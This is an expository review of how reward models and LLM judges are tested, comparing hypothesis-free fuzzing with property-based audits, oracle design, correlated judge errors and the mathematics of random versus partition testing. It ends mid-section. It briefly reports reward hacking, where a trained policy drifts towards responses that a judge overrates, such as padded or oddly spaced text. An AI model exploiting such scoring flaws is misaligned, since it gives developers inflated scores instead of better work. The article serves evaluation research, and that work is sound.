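# Hypothesis-free fuzzing and specification-driven audits of reward models and LLM judges

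## Reward models, LLM judges and two ways of testing them

Developers of large language models (LLMs) train them partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the good ones. An ordinary program can score the answers to some tasks, for example by checking a sum or running tests on code. Advice, explanations and most everyday writing cannot be checked this way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that another model usually scores these instead.

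That other model may be a reward model, trained on human or AI preferences to give a prompt and response a numerical score, or an LLM judge, a language model given written instructions to grade a response or choose between two. Both are learned objectives, which are scoring rules that come from a trained model and that developers use to train or evaluate another model.

Reward models and LLM judges make scoring errors, and people look for these errors in two ways. One is to search automatically without starting from a list of suspected flaws, an idea borrowed from fuzzing in software testing. The other is to specify how scores should behave and test whether they do.

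### Training a reward model on preference pairs

Developers train reward models on comparisons between responses. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which crowdworkers see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer, following the developer's guidelines. A single mark often has to cover several aims, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

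To get from marks to scores, developers mostly rely on a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength $p$, and that item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the next step. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, so that $r$ can be any number, and divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$. With $d = r_i - r_j$ for the gap, the probability becomes

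$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(d), \qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

The $r$ values are the reward scores. The formula uses only the difference between them, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4.2 means little by itself. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the formula doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to the scores for another. To show that a score is wrong, a tester therefore nearly always has to compare it with a second score.

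The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, training lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person would pick the chosen response is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%, and the loss is 0.31. Equal scores would give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. If the scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 27% and the loss would rise to 1.31, and training would change the scores more strongly to correct the order.

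The loss has no term for why people chose an answer. If people tend to choose fuller answers, and fuller answers tend to be longer, a score that rises with length will also lower the loss. Only pairs in which the better answer is not the longer one can distinguish quality from length, and a dataset may contain few of them.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no preference training of this kind. Someone writes instructions, adds the user's question and one or two responses, and a general-purpose language model produces a verdict. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. It lists the qualities to weigh (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail) and includes instructions to ignore the order and length of the two responses. The model must give a short explanation, then choose A, B or a tie. Whoever writes the prompt can thus explicitly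 forbid a bias, but only a test can show whether the instruction works.

Other judges grade one response at a time. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the judges gave whole-number grades from 0 to 9. The training reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, so a judge split evenly between 6 and 7 gave a reward of 6.5. Some systems add a rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a component that writes criteria for the task and a judge that checks the response against them.

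Researchers use these terms loosely. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts reward models as judges too, calling them "discriminative" judges, which output a single number, as opposed to "generative" ones, which write out an evaluation. For testing, the form of the output matters more than the name. A reward model gives each response a finely graded score, so even a slight preference produces a measurable difference. If a judge only picks a winner, the same preference may affect its verdict only when the two responses are otherwise close.

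### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It writes responses to a batch of prompts, the learned objective scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to Lambert, this often continues for thousands or millions of batches, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. Best-of-N sampling uses less compute and leaves the policy unchanged. It samples several responses, scores them all and keeps the best.

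LLM judges also make many of the comparisons between finished models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls them the dominant way of evaluating language models. Developers also use the judges' verdicts as preference data in place of human ratings.

A scoring error that would hardly matter in a one-off comparison can matter a good deal in training, because the policy produces many responses and shifts towards those that score well, including any that score well by mistake. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Liu and colleagues observed it when they trained policies against judges.

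### Fuzzing and property-based testing

In 1990, Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" for a program that fed random characters to another program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2019) defines fuzzing more broadly, as running a program on inputs drawn from beyond the expected range. In practice, a fuzzer runs the program many times, and an automatic check, called the oracle, detects whether each run went wrong. Early fuzzers checked only for crashes. Later ones often start from well-formed inputs, alter them, and keep the altered inputs that reach new parts of the code.

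Much of fuzzing's appeal is that testers can find faults without a theory of what is wrong with a particular program, because a crash is a fault in almost any program.

Property-based testing also runs a program on many generated inputs, but it checks the results against a stated rule. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) traces it to QuickCheck, a Haskell library by Claessen and Hughes, and gives the example that reversing a list twice should restore it. Any generated list that breaks this rule is a concrete counterexample. Even if every generated list passes, an untested one could still break the rule.

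The faults a test finds then depend on which rules the tester thought of. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sorting function. The test generates lists of whole numbers, including empty lists and lists with repeats, and checks that the output is in order. A function that silently drops some of the numbers passes every time. The test catches this fault only if it also checks that the output contains exactly the numbers that went in.

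The same study compared the two approaches on real software, including the compilers GCC and Clang. On those compilers, two specialised fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes, while property-based tests written by an AI agent found 4, and the two approaches had no crashes in common. The fuzzers reached more of the compilers' code, but most of the bugs that the property-based tests found across the study's ten programs were wrong results, which a check for crashes cannot detect. The crash counts are small and compilers are not reward models, but at least in ordinary software, the two approaches find partly different faults.

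### One reward model with two flaws

A reward model returns a score for almost any string instead of crashing, and a tester can't tell from the score alone whether it is wrong. To fuzz a reward model, the tester generates or alters many responses, scores them, and flags suspicious cases using some signal other than a crash. This is called hypothesis-free or attribute-agnostic search, an automated search for failures that starts without a list of attributes to test. An attribute here is any feature of a response that a tester can describe in words and check as present or absent, such as bold type or an apology.

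Property-based testing carries over more directly to reward models and LLM judges. A specification-driven audit starts from properties, which are statements of how scores should behave, such as "rewording a response without changing its meaning leaves its score unchanged". The auditor then generates responses, rewords them, and compares the scores.

Imagine a reward model with two flaws. It gives higher scores to longer answers, even when the extra text is padding, and to answers with extra spaces between the words. A plain, correct answer scores 1.0. The same answer with two sentences of padding scores 1.8, and the same answer with triple spaces scores 1.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that a person would prefer the padded version to the plain one 69% of the time and the one with triple spaces 62% of the time, though few people would choose either.

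An auditor listing suspected biases would probably include length but not spacing, and published lists support this. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five style-related biases, starting with length. The seven attributes in *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for reducing bias in reward models, are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Zhou and colleagues test twelve biases, including length. The lists of seven and twelve both include formatting but don't mention spacing. A test of formatting would normally try headings or bold type, and would detect stray spaces only by chance.

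Both flaws occur in real reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found that problems with length persist in five high-quality models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found the spacing flaw in a leading open-weight model in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*.

A given scorer may not have every flaw on the list. Across 21 LLM judges, Norman and colleagues measured almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict (below 0.011 in every case). In *Judging the Judges* (2026), which paired responses with expanded versions of themselves, three judges favoured the longer version, a Claude judge leaned towards the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. The two results do not directly conflict, since the first comes from ordinary pairs of answers under a single set of instructions and the second from deliberate expansions. But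 auditors need to test each scorer separately for length bias.

### Failures and biases

A failure is one input that the learned objective scores wrongly, while a bias is a systematic preference for an attribute that should not raise the score. Preferring an attribute is not always a bias, because attributes sometimes deserve credit. In *Judging the Judges*, when the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, every judge correctly chose the longer one at least 88% of the time.

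A reward model or judge can fail without being biased. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two responses to a question about the square root of 36, one answering 6 and the other answering 7 "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that picks 7 has got the arithmetic wrong, but may not have been swayed by any irrelevant feature of the text. They call this a judgment error, reserve the word bias for systematic effects of irrelevant attributes, and criticize earlier benchmarks for mixing the two. Wang and colleagues make a related point about earlier methods, which found individual inputs that fool a reward model. Such inputs do not easily yield a general description of what is wrong with the model.

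A bias may change the outcome of only some comparisons. In the imaginary reward model, extra spaces add 0.5 to an answer's score. If a good answer would otherwise score 2 points more than a poor one, adding any number of extra spaces to the poor one leaves the order unchanged. If the gap is 0.3, the spaces reverse the order. So one reversed pair is weak evidence of a bias, and an average bonus of 0.5 does not identify the prompts on which the ranking will be wrong.

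### Hypothesis-free and black-box

"Hypothesis-free" and "black-box" are often confused. A search is hypothesis-free if the tester starts without a list of attributes, and black-box if the tester can observe only the system's inputs and outputs, not its internals. Software testing has long kept the two ideas separate. Manès and colleagues sort fuzzers into black-box ones, white-box ones that analyse the program's internals, and grey-box ones that obtain partial information, such as which code ran.

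Work on reward models covers every combination of testing with or without a prior hypothesis and with or without access to the model's internals. The search by Wang and colleagues places no prior restriction on the biases it looks for and needs only inputs and outputs, so it is both hypothesis-free and black-box. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues is also black-box but uses a fixed list of biases. *SteerRM* (2026) starts from a single named attribute, Markdown formatting, and traces it to features inside the reward model.

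Christian and colleagues provide the remaining case, a search that uses no list of attributes but is not black-box. They first had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol; the vocabularies held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.) This step used no list and needed only the models' scores. For longer answers there are too many combinations to score them all, so they used a list-free optimisation method that follows the model's gradients, which requires access to its internals.

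Someone who can reach a commercial judge only through its public interface cannot use gradient methods. They can still run a search that needs only verdicts, and they can audit the judge against written properties.

It is less clear which classes of failure each method finds reliably rather than by luck. An audit finds the length flaw if length is on its list, but will most likely miss the spaces. A hypothesis-free search could find either flaw or neither, depending on the responses it tries. The judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has no telltale attribute for an audit to list, although an audit that tested a property about correct arithmetic would expose it.

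## What a hypothesis-free search still assumes

The case for searching without a list of suspected flaws is that the search can find flaws nobody thought of, while a list covers only what its writers thought of.

A list of properties limits the kinds of misbehaviour an audit can detect, but a broad property can still catch individual faults that its author never imagined. For example, an auditor who checks that rewording leaves the score unchanged may discover a preference for one particular word.

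A hypothesis-free search doesn't need a list of attributes, but somebody still has to supply a generator, which produces the inputs to try, and an oracle, which decides whether the resulting scores are wrong. To report biases as well as single failures, the search also needs a vocabulary for describing the biases. Suppose a reward model gives extra points for triple spaces. The search will miss this flaw if the generator never produces triple spaces, or if the oracle rewards them too. If the vocabulary has no term for spacing, the search may find odd responses without anyone learning what they have in common.

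### Knowing that an output is wrong

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. For 1900 it returns "false". To judge that answer, a tester must know that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. For most programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

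Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by what a tester would cite to defend a verdict: a written specification, a second program, an earlier version of the same program, a person, or only what a language model learned in training. They keep this separate from how the verdict is computed. Two LLM judges can work identically even though one applies a written rule and the other relies on its own knowledge. A judge that relies on its own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it.

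The easiest oracle to use is a crash, because it requires no knowledge of the right answer. As Manès and colleagues explain, the operating system already reports fatal errors, so the fuzzer can detect them with almost no overhead. But some serious faults don't cause a crash. For example, a program that overwrites a pointer with another valid address may run to the end and return a wrong result. Developers therefore compile in extra checks, called sanitizers, which stop the program when it does something forbidden, such as reading memory outside its bounds. A popular sanitizer for memory errors slows programs by 73% on average.

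In *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, Ding and Le Goues (2021) analysed 23,907 bugs that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found in 316 open-source projects between 2016 and 2020. The service used oracles of this kind, counting a crash, a timeout, a failed assertion or a sanitizer alarm as an error.

- About 52% of the bugs mainly threatened availability. They included timeouts, memory exhaustion and other faults that stop a program from running.
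- Another 23% pointed to unintended logic, such as integer overflows, failed assertions and division by zero.
- Dangerous memory reads, which can leak confidential data, made up 14%.
- Buffer overflow writes, through which an attacker may be able to run code, made up 2%.

Only 98 of the bugs had an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, a public register of security flaws, and 80 of those 98 were dangerous memory reads or writes. Ding and Le Goues describe thousands of the bugs as severe, so the lack of an entry doesn't mean a bug was harmless. They suggest that developers without a security background might not know the impact of an entry, or might not want to go through the process of requesting one.

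If a program finished normally with a wrong answer, OSS-Fuzz reported nothing unless some check in the code covered that case. It caught even the logic bugs because something turned them into a detectable failure. Nearly 1,700 of the bugs were failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that a developer writes into a program because it should always hold, so finding these bugs depended on expectations that people had written down.

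Fuzzing results are biased towards flaws that are easy to detect from crashes. In *Pipe-Cleaner*, Naaktgeboren, Tolmach and colleagues (2024) call this the crash bias problem. Their fuzzer enforces security rules that developers write. With suitable rules, it could detect programs that leave secrets in memory they have released, even if this doesn't cause a crash.

### Why a score never crashes

A reward model runs every text through the same arithmetic and returns a number, and any number is a valid output. The imaginary reward model's score looks normal even when it includes the undeserved bonus for triple spaces. The surrounding software can fail, for example on a text that is too long, but such a failure doesn't show how well the model scores texts.

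An LLM judge comes slightly closer to crashing, because it can write something that isn't a verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and fewer than 0.1% of their responses contained no readable verdict. Measured against the majority answer of 100 people, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items in the main dataset. A search that looked only for unreadable responses would have missed nearly all of those errors.

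*Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023), which describes testing at Meta, points out that detecting failures other than crashes requires knowing what a system is intended to do as well as what it does. A reward model is intended to rank responses by quality, which no simple program can check. Fuzzing a learned objective therefore can't rely on crashes as its oracle, as fuzzing ordinary software can, and the replacements all require some knowledge of what a good response is.

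### Oracles that can replace the crash

Database software has a similar problem because a query can silently return the wrong rows. Random query generators had made database systems crash, but according to *Testing Database Engines via Pivoted Query Synthesis* (2020), they could not detect wrong results. One remedy is to check a metamorphic relation. This is a property that relates the output for an input to the output for a changed version of that input, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either.

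Zhong and Rigger (2025), in *Scaling Automated Database System Testing*, tested 18 database systems with two such relations. The more productive one compares a query for all the rows of a table with three queries for the rows where a condition is true, false or undefined. The three results together should contain the same rows as the first. SQLite had a bug, about ten years old, that made it return a table's only row for both a condition and its opposite. The two relations exposed 140 bugs that gave wrong results. Zhong and Rigger also observed that database fuzzers can reach more of the code than their tool does. Running faulty code is not enough to find a bug, though, if the oracle can't recognise a wrong answer.

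A search that relies on a metamorphic relation has no list of attributes, but it still depends on at least one rule that somebody wrote down. Logic guarantees that a database's partial answers add up, but for text, someone has to decide that two versions deserve the same score, a difficulty that also arises in audits of LLM judges. The search also misses consistent errors, since a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 may accept it in every rewording.

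Testers can also use differential testing, in which they compare a program with a second implementation and treat disagreement as a possible bug. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, did this for Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for stating who may do what in an application. They wrote a short, readable model of its core components in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and a fast production version in Rust. They then checked that the two gave the same results on millions of random inputs. For parts without a model, they tested properties instead, for example that printing a policy as text and reading it back must yield the same policy.

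These tests found 21 bugs, 10 by comparing the model with production code and 11 by checking properties. Only one was a crash. A separate test that fed random bytes to the parser found nothing. The print-and-read-back property exposed six different faults, including missing parentheses and wrongly handled escape characters, although no one had listed those faults beforehand.

Disagreement doesn't establish which side is wrong. In one of the ten cases, the Lean model was wrong because it rejected a valid network address. In another, the two versions measured the length of a string in different units, and the team eventually dropped the feature as confusing. Two reward models also have no common scale for their scores, so a tester can compare only which of two responses each model prefers.

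Human labels need neither a formal rule nor a second model. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) reports the view that the end user is the only possible oracle. But *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that a single true oracle exists even for ordinary software, since engineers and users may disagree about what behaviour is correct. Reward models add a further problem because people supplied much of their training data. If crowdworkers tended to choose padded answers, similar crowdworkers who later review a padded answer may well agree with the reward model's score.

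### What the generator leaves out

Disselkoen and colleagues also explain why their tests missed nine bugs. For three, the generators never produced a triggering input, usually because such inputs were too rare. Three needed malformed policies or schemas, which the generators did not systematically produce. The remaining three were in parts of the public interface that no test called. They write that the framework is "inherently unable" to find bugs outside the scope of its generators.

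One of the missed bugs made the validator, the component that checks policies for type errors, run forever on certain inputs. Millions of random tests did not trigger it. The team found it while trying to prove that the validator always stops.

A generator can also produce many inputs that are within its scope but exercise very little of the program. In a typical Cedar run, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false". Adding another generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

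The choice of generator also affects which responses a reward model is tested on. A language model asked for alternative answers will mostly write tidy prose and rarely use triple spaces. A generator that changes characters at random will soon produce stray spaces, but hardly ever a fluent argument for a false conclusion.

### Finding words for a bias

A search may produce far more failures than anyone can read. In Zhong and Rigger's study, the tool found over 60,000 bug-triggering test cases an hour on one database, CrateDB. It grouped them by the query language features they used, which left about 36 cases to inspect. Those cases contained 11 distinct bugs.

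The developers had marked those features in the generator beforehand, and the quality of the grouping depended on them. Two ways of writing "not equal" counted as separate features, so one fault could appear as two. Unrelated faults could also end up in one group if their queries had the same features.

Searches for reward-model biases have to group their results too. Suppose a search has found several hundred overrated answers, some with triple spaces and some with unnecessary headings. If the only available label is "formatting", they would all be grouped together, and a developer who fixed the headings problem might think the whole bias was gone. If a language model writes the descriptions, the search is limited to features that the model identifies and can describe. Either way, the search relies on part of the list again, but only after it has found the failures. A search that reports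 single failures doesn't need the list.

### When the oracle has the same flaw

A search that looks for disagreement between a reward model and an oracle can report a failure only where the oracle does not make the same mistake. For example, if the oracle is a second model and both models prefer padded answers, they will both choose a padded answer over a concise one, and the search will report nothing because they agree. Trying more padded answers doesn't help, because the models will agree on those too.

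*DeepXplore* (2017), an early tool for comparing neural networks, acknowledged this limit. It dismissed it as minor in practice, arguing that most networks are built and trained independently and are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Recent measurements on LLM judges suggest the opposite. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses for which the better response was known. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues then adjusted for question difficulty, which could cause shared errors, using weaker judges to measure it. The average correlation among the study's six frontier judges hardly changed on this dataset. The study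 did not identify the cause of the correlation.

How many failures this hides depends on the error rates and on the correlation. If the judge under test errs with probability $p$, the oracle with probability $q$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

The table applies this formula to 1,000 pairs on which a frontier judge makes 80 errors. The first row is hypothetical, and the other two use rounded averages from Hossain and colleagues, who found that frontier judges shared few errors with smaller open-weight judges.

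| Oracle | Oracle's error rate | Correlation of errors | Failures reported | Failures hidden | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent judge | 8% | 0 | 74 | 6 | 74 |
| Another frontier judge | 8% | 0.56 | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| Smaller open-weight judge | 34% | 0.07 | 44 | 36 | 304 |

So the second frontier judge would miss about 60% of the failures. The open-weight judge would miss somewhat fewer, but nearly nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

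These are averages over all kinds of error. For a specific bias, the overlap may be complete or absent. An oracle that shares the bias toward padding but is unaffected by spacing can help expose the triple spaces but not the padding.

### Getting around shared errors

An obvious reply is to use several oracles. What they add depends on how different their errors are. With $n$ judges and an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard estimate of the number of independent votes is

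$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and had an average correlation of 0.39 on the main dataset, which gives 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the number above 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. On 29 of those, they gave the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

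Studies disagree on whether a panel beats its best member. Kohli found that the best single judge matched or outperformed the panel. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for e-commerce data. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a judge from a new family contributed more than another prompt for a family already on the panel.

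Mixing strong and weak judges also helps. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

The oracles don't all have to be language models. A calculator would expose the judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36, regardless of how other judges score the answer. But somebody has to build each such check, and it covers only the questions it was built for.

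Human review is another reply, but it depends on which cases people review. If they look only at disagreements, they can weed out false alarms but will miss the cases where both models are wrong. To find those, they would also have to read a sample of the agreements. In the example with two frontier judges, the models agree on 936 of the 1,000 pairs and are both wrong on 48 of those, so a reviewer would have to read about 20 agreements, on average, to find one hidden failure. People share errors too, though apparently less than models do. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the judges.

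Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted, labelled examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Some of their experiments used 100 examples. A judge with an 8% error rate would make only about eight errors on a set that size, which is little evidence for either estimate. The labels also cover only responses that somebody selected in advance, while a search generates new ones. The more unusual the new responses are, the less can be inferred from the labelled set about the oracle's reliability on them.

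Testers can also plant faults and check whether the oracle detects them. Only 13 of the 83 studies in Mughal and Bilal's review checked their oracles this way. For a reward-model search, this could mean adding padding to good answers and checking whether the oracle still ranks the originals higher. This would reveal an oracle that favors padding, but testers would have to think of padding first.

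## The chance that a test set hits a failure

Even with a perfect oracle, a search finds a failure only if it tries an input that triggers one. The chance of that depends on how many tests are run and which inputs they use. Software researchers have argued since the late 1970s about whether testers should draw inputs at random or first divide them into groups and test every group. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the dispute to a 1979 textbook that called random testing probably the poorest method available and a 1978 textbook that recommended it for the final test of a program.

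Random testing is a simple model of hypothesis-free search, and partition testing (testing by groups) is a simple model of a specification-driven audit. Neither model is exact. Many hypothesis-free searches alter inputs that already look promising, which is better than drawing each one blindly. A specification both directs tests to certain inputs and defines which scores are wrong, but the mathematics of this debate covers only the choice of inputs and assumes that the tester recognises every failure.

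### Two formulas and an example

Let the failure rate $\theta$ be the share of inputs that a learned objective scores wrongly. A single random test misses with probability $1-\theta$, and $n$ independent tests all miss with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1-(1-\theta)^n.$$

In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into subdomains that don't overlap, such as answers with lists and answers without. Subdomain $i$ has its own failure rate $\theta_i$ and receives $n_i$ tests, so

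$$P_{\text{partition}} = 1-\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i}.$$

Suppose a reward model misjudges one response in 1,000, and a tester runs 1,000 random tests. The probability of finding a failure is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 0.632. Now suppose the tester divides the responses into ten subdomains of equal size, and all the failures lie in one of them. The failure rate there is 0.01. With 100 tests in each subdomain, the probability of finding a failure is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 0.634, which is almost the same as without the division.

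| Where the 1,000 tests go | Chance of at least one hit | Expected number of hits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anywhere, at random | 0.632 | 1 |
| 100 in each subdomain | 0.634 | 1 |
| All in the failing subdomain | over 0.999 | 10 |
| All in one of the other subdomains | 0 | 0 |
| 550 in the failing subdomain, 50 in each of the others | 0.996 | 5.5 |
| 550 in one of the other subdomains, 50 in each of the rest | 0.395 | 0.5 |

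A specification helps when it identifies the right subdomain. Putting every test into one subdomain beats random testing only if the tester has a better than 63% chance of picking the right one. A tester guessing among ten subdomains would be right 10% of the time. The hedged plan, which puts 550 tests in the suspected subdomain, beats random testing only if that chance is above about 40%.

A narrower subdomain can help much more. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains triple spaces and that the reward model overrates every such response. An auditor who already suspects spacing needs one test, while a random search needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including at least one response with triple spaces.

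### Why dividing the inputs gains so little

*An Evaluation of Random Testing* (Duran and Ntafos, 1984) made the first careful comparison of random and partition testing. Its simulations suggested that random testing is often more effective for the same effort. They used 25 or 50 subdomains, with one partition test in each. A subdomain had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 5% of them. On average, 32 random tests did as well as 25 partition tests, and random testing doesn't require the tester to define subdomains.

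This result depends on failures being common. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) reproduced the simulation and found that about 4% of all inputs failed on average, far more than in a program ready for release. The simulation also made a subdomain's size independent of its failure rate, so failures weren't concentrated in small subdomains that random tests would miss.

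Hamlet and Taylor then varied the number of subdomains, the tests per subdomain and the failure rates. Partition testing was always more effective, but random testing was always at least 80% as effective. They also worked out a simple case with $K$ equally likely subdomains, one test in each, and all the failures in a single subdomain. In that case, partition testing is noticeably better only when $K$ is of the same order as $1/\theta$. At a failure rate of 0.001, random testing is 98% as effective with 50 subdomains and 63% with 1,000. Published lists of reward-model biases have about a dozen entries at most, so an audit based on one can't gain much just from dividing up the responses, and its entries have to be good guesses about where the failures are.

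The results changed when Hamlet and Taylor placed failures where random tests seldom go. In one simulation, they gave each of 24 such subdomains a small chance of failing on every input. Partition testing was clearly better when that chance was 1% or more, but random testing was better at 0.1%. The subdomains were equally hard to reach in both cases, so the difference came from how likely they were to fail.

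Hamlet and Taylor concluded from simulations that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. Making the failing subdomains much less uniform reduced its effectiveness by at most 22%, although many testers had assumed that a good partition has uniform subdomains, so that one test can stand for all the inputs in a group. Hamlet and Taylor recommended "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code by the least experienced programmer, code that has failed before, and code that makes its designer uneasy. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent to code that has failed before is a bias already found in similar models, such as a preference for length.

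### How a division can make testing worse

Weyuker and Jeng studied the question with a formal model in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* (1991). One of their results, as Chen and colleagues restate it, is that partition testing is never worse than random testing if all subdomains have the same size and receive the same number of tests. If the failures are also spread evenly, the two methods are equally good.

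When the groups differ in size, partition testing can do much worse than random testing. Suppose 91% of responses are ordinary prose, nine unusual formats account for 1% each, and an auditor runs 100 tests on each of these ten groups. If the failing 0.1% of responses are all ordinary prose, the chance of a hit is only 10%, compared with 63% for random testing, because 900 of the 1,000 tests go to formats without failures. If the failures are all in one unusual format, a tenth of the responses in that format fail, and the audit is almost certain to find one. An auditor who tests every item on a list equally is therefore assuming that rare items fail more often than common ones.

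A tester who doesn't want to make that bet can allocate tests in proportion to size. If subdomain $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the inputs and receives $np_i$ tests, the probability that every test misses is

$$\prod_i(1-\theta_i)^{np_i} \le \Big(\sum_i p_i(1-\theta_i)\Big)^n=(1-\theta)^n.$$

The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. The right-hand side is the probability that $n$ random tests all miss, so proportional allocation can't do worse than random testing. In the example, proportional allocation puts 910 tests into ordinary prose and 10 into each unusual format. The chance of a hit is then 63% if the failures are in prose and 65% if they are in one of the formats.

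Chen and colleagues report a proof that no other allocation gives this guarantee for every program. A tester who knows something about the failures can do better, so Chen and colleagues do not call this allocation the best. In programs with planted errors, a refined version with one test in each of many equal subdomains improved on random testing by only 7.5% on average.

In adaptive random testing, the tester generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from the inputs already tried, without dividing inputs into groups. In an experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, this found the first failure with up to 50% fewer tests in 9 of 12 programs. In the other three programs, the failing inputs were isolated points instead of clusters, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

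To use this method on text, a tester must choose a measure of distance between responses, and the choice could hide a flaw. For example, a measure based on meaning would place a response and its triple-spaced copy close together, so the search would tend to avoid testing the copy after the original.

### When the failure rates are unknown

These comparisons treat each subdomain's failure rate as a fixed number, although testers usually don't know it. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, modelled the rates as random variables and found that assuming fixed rates had systematically biased the comparisons towards random testing. If the rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a fault, and with $k$ subdomains it can be up to $k$ times as likely.

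A small example shows where a factor of $k$ could come from. Suppose there are ten subdomains, and one of them contains nearly all the inputs. Each subdomain has an independent 1% chance that all its inputs fail. Ten random tests will almost certainly all land in the large subdomain, so the last nine add almost no information, and the probability of finding a failure is about 1%. One test in each subdomain finds a failure with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%.

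This is a good argument for auditing a long list of attributes even when none of them is especially suspect. It relies on the tester having no reason to expect fewer failures in a small region than in a large one. Gutjahr also found partition testing consistently better in a related model where failure rates are dependent. That model may suit reward models better, because a reward model that overrates padding in advice probably overrates it in explanations too.

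*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) likewise defends partition testing and argues that some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency are incorrect. Both works are consistent with the arithmetic in the table, but they differ from the earlier studies in what they assume about the failures before testing begins. The chance of at least one hit also counts every failure equally, even those that training or ordinary use would never reach.

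### How much a systematic test may cost

So far, we have assumed that every test takes the same time, but a carefully chosen test usually takes longer than a random one. In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) asked how much longer a systematic test may take before random testing becomes more efficient.

They gave the systematic tester a large advantage. In their model, the inputs fall into $k$ partitions, and either every input in a partition reveals the same error or none does. The systematic tester knows where the partitions are, though not which ones fail, and tests each exactly once. Each systematic test takes $c$ times as long as a random test. The goal is to reach partitions that together hold a share $x$ of all inputs.

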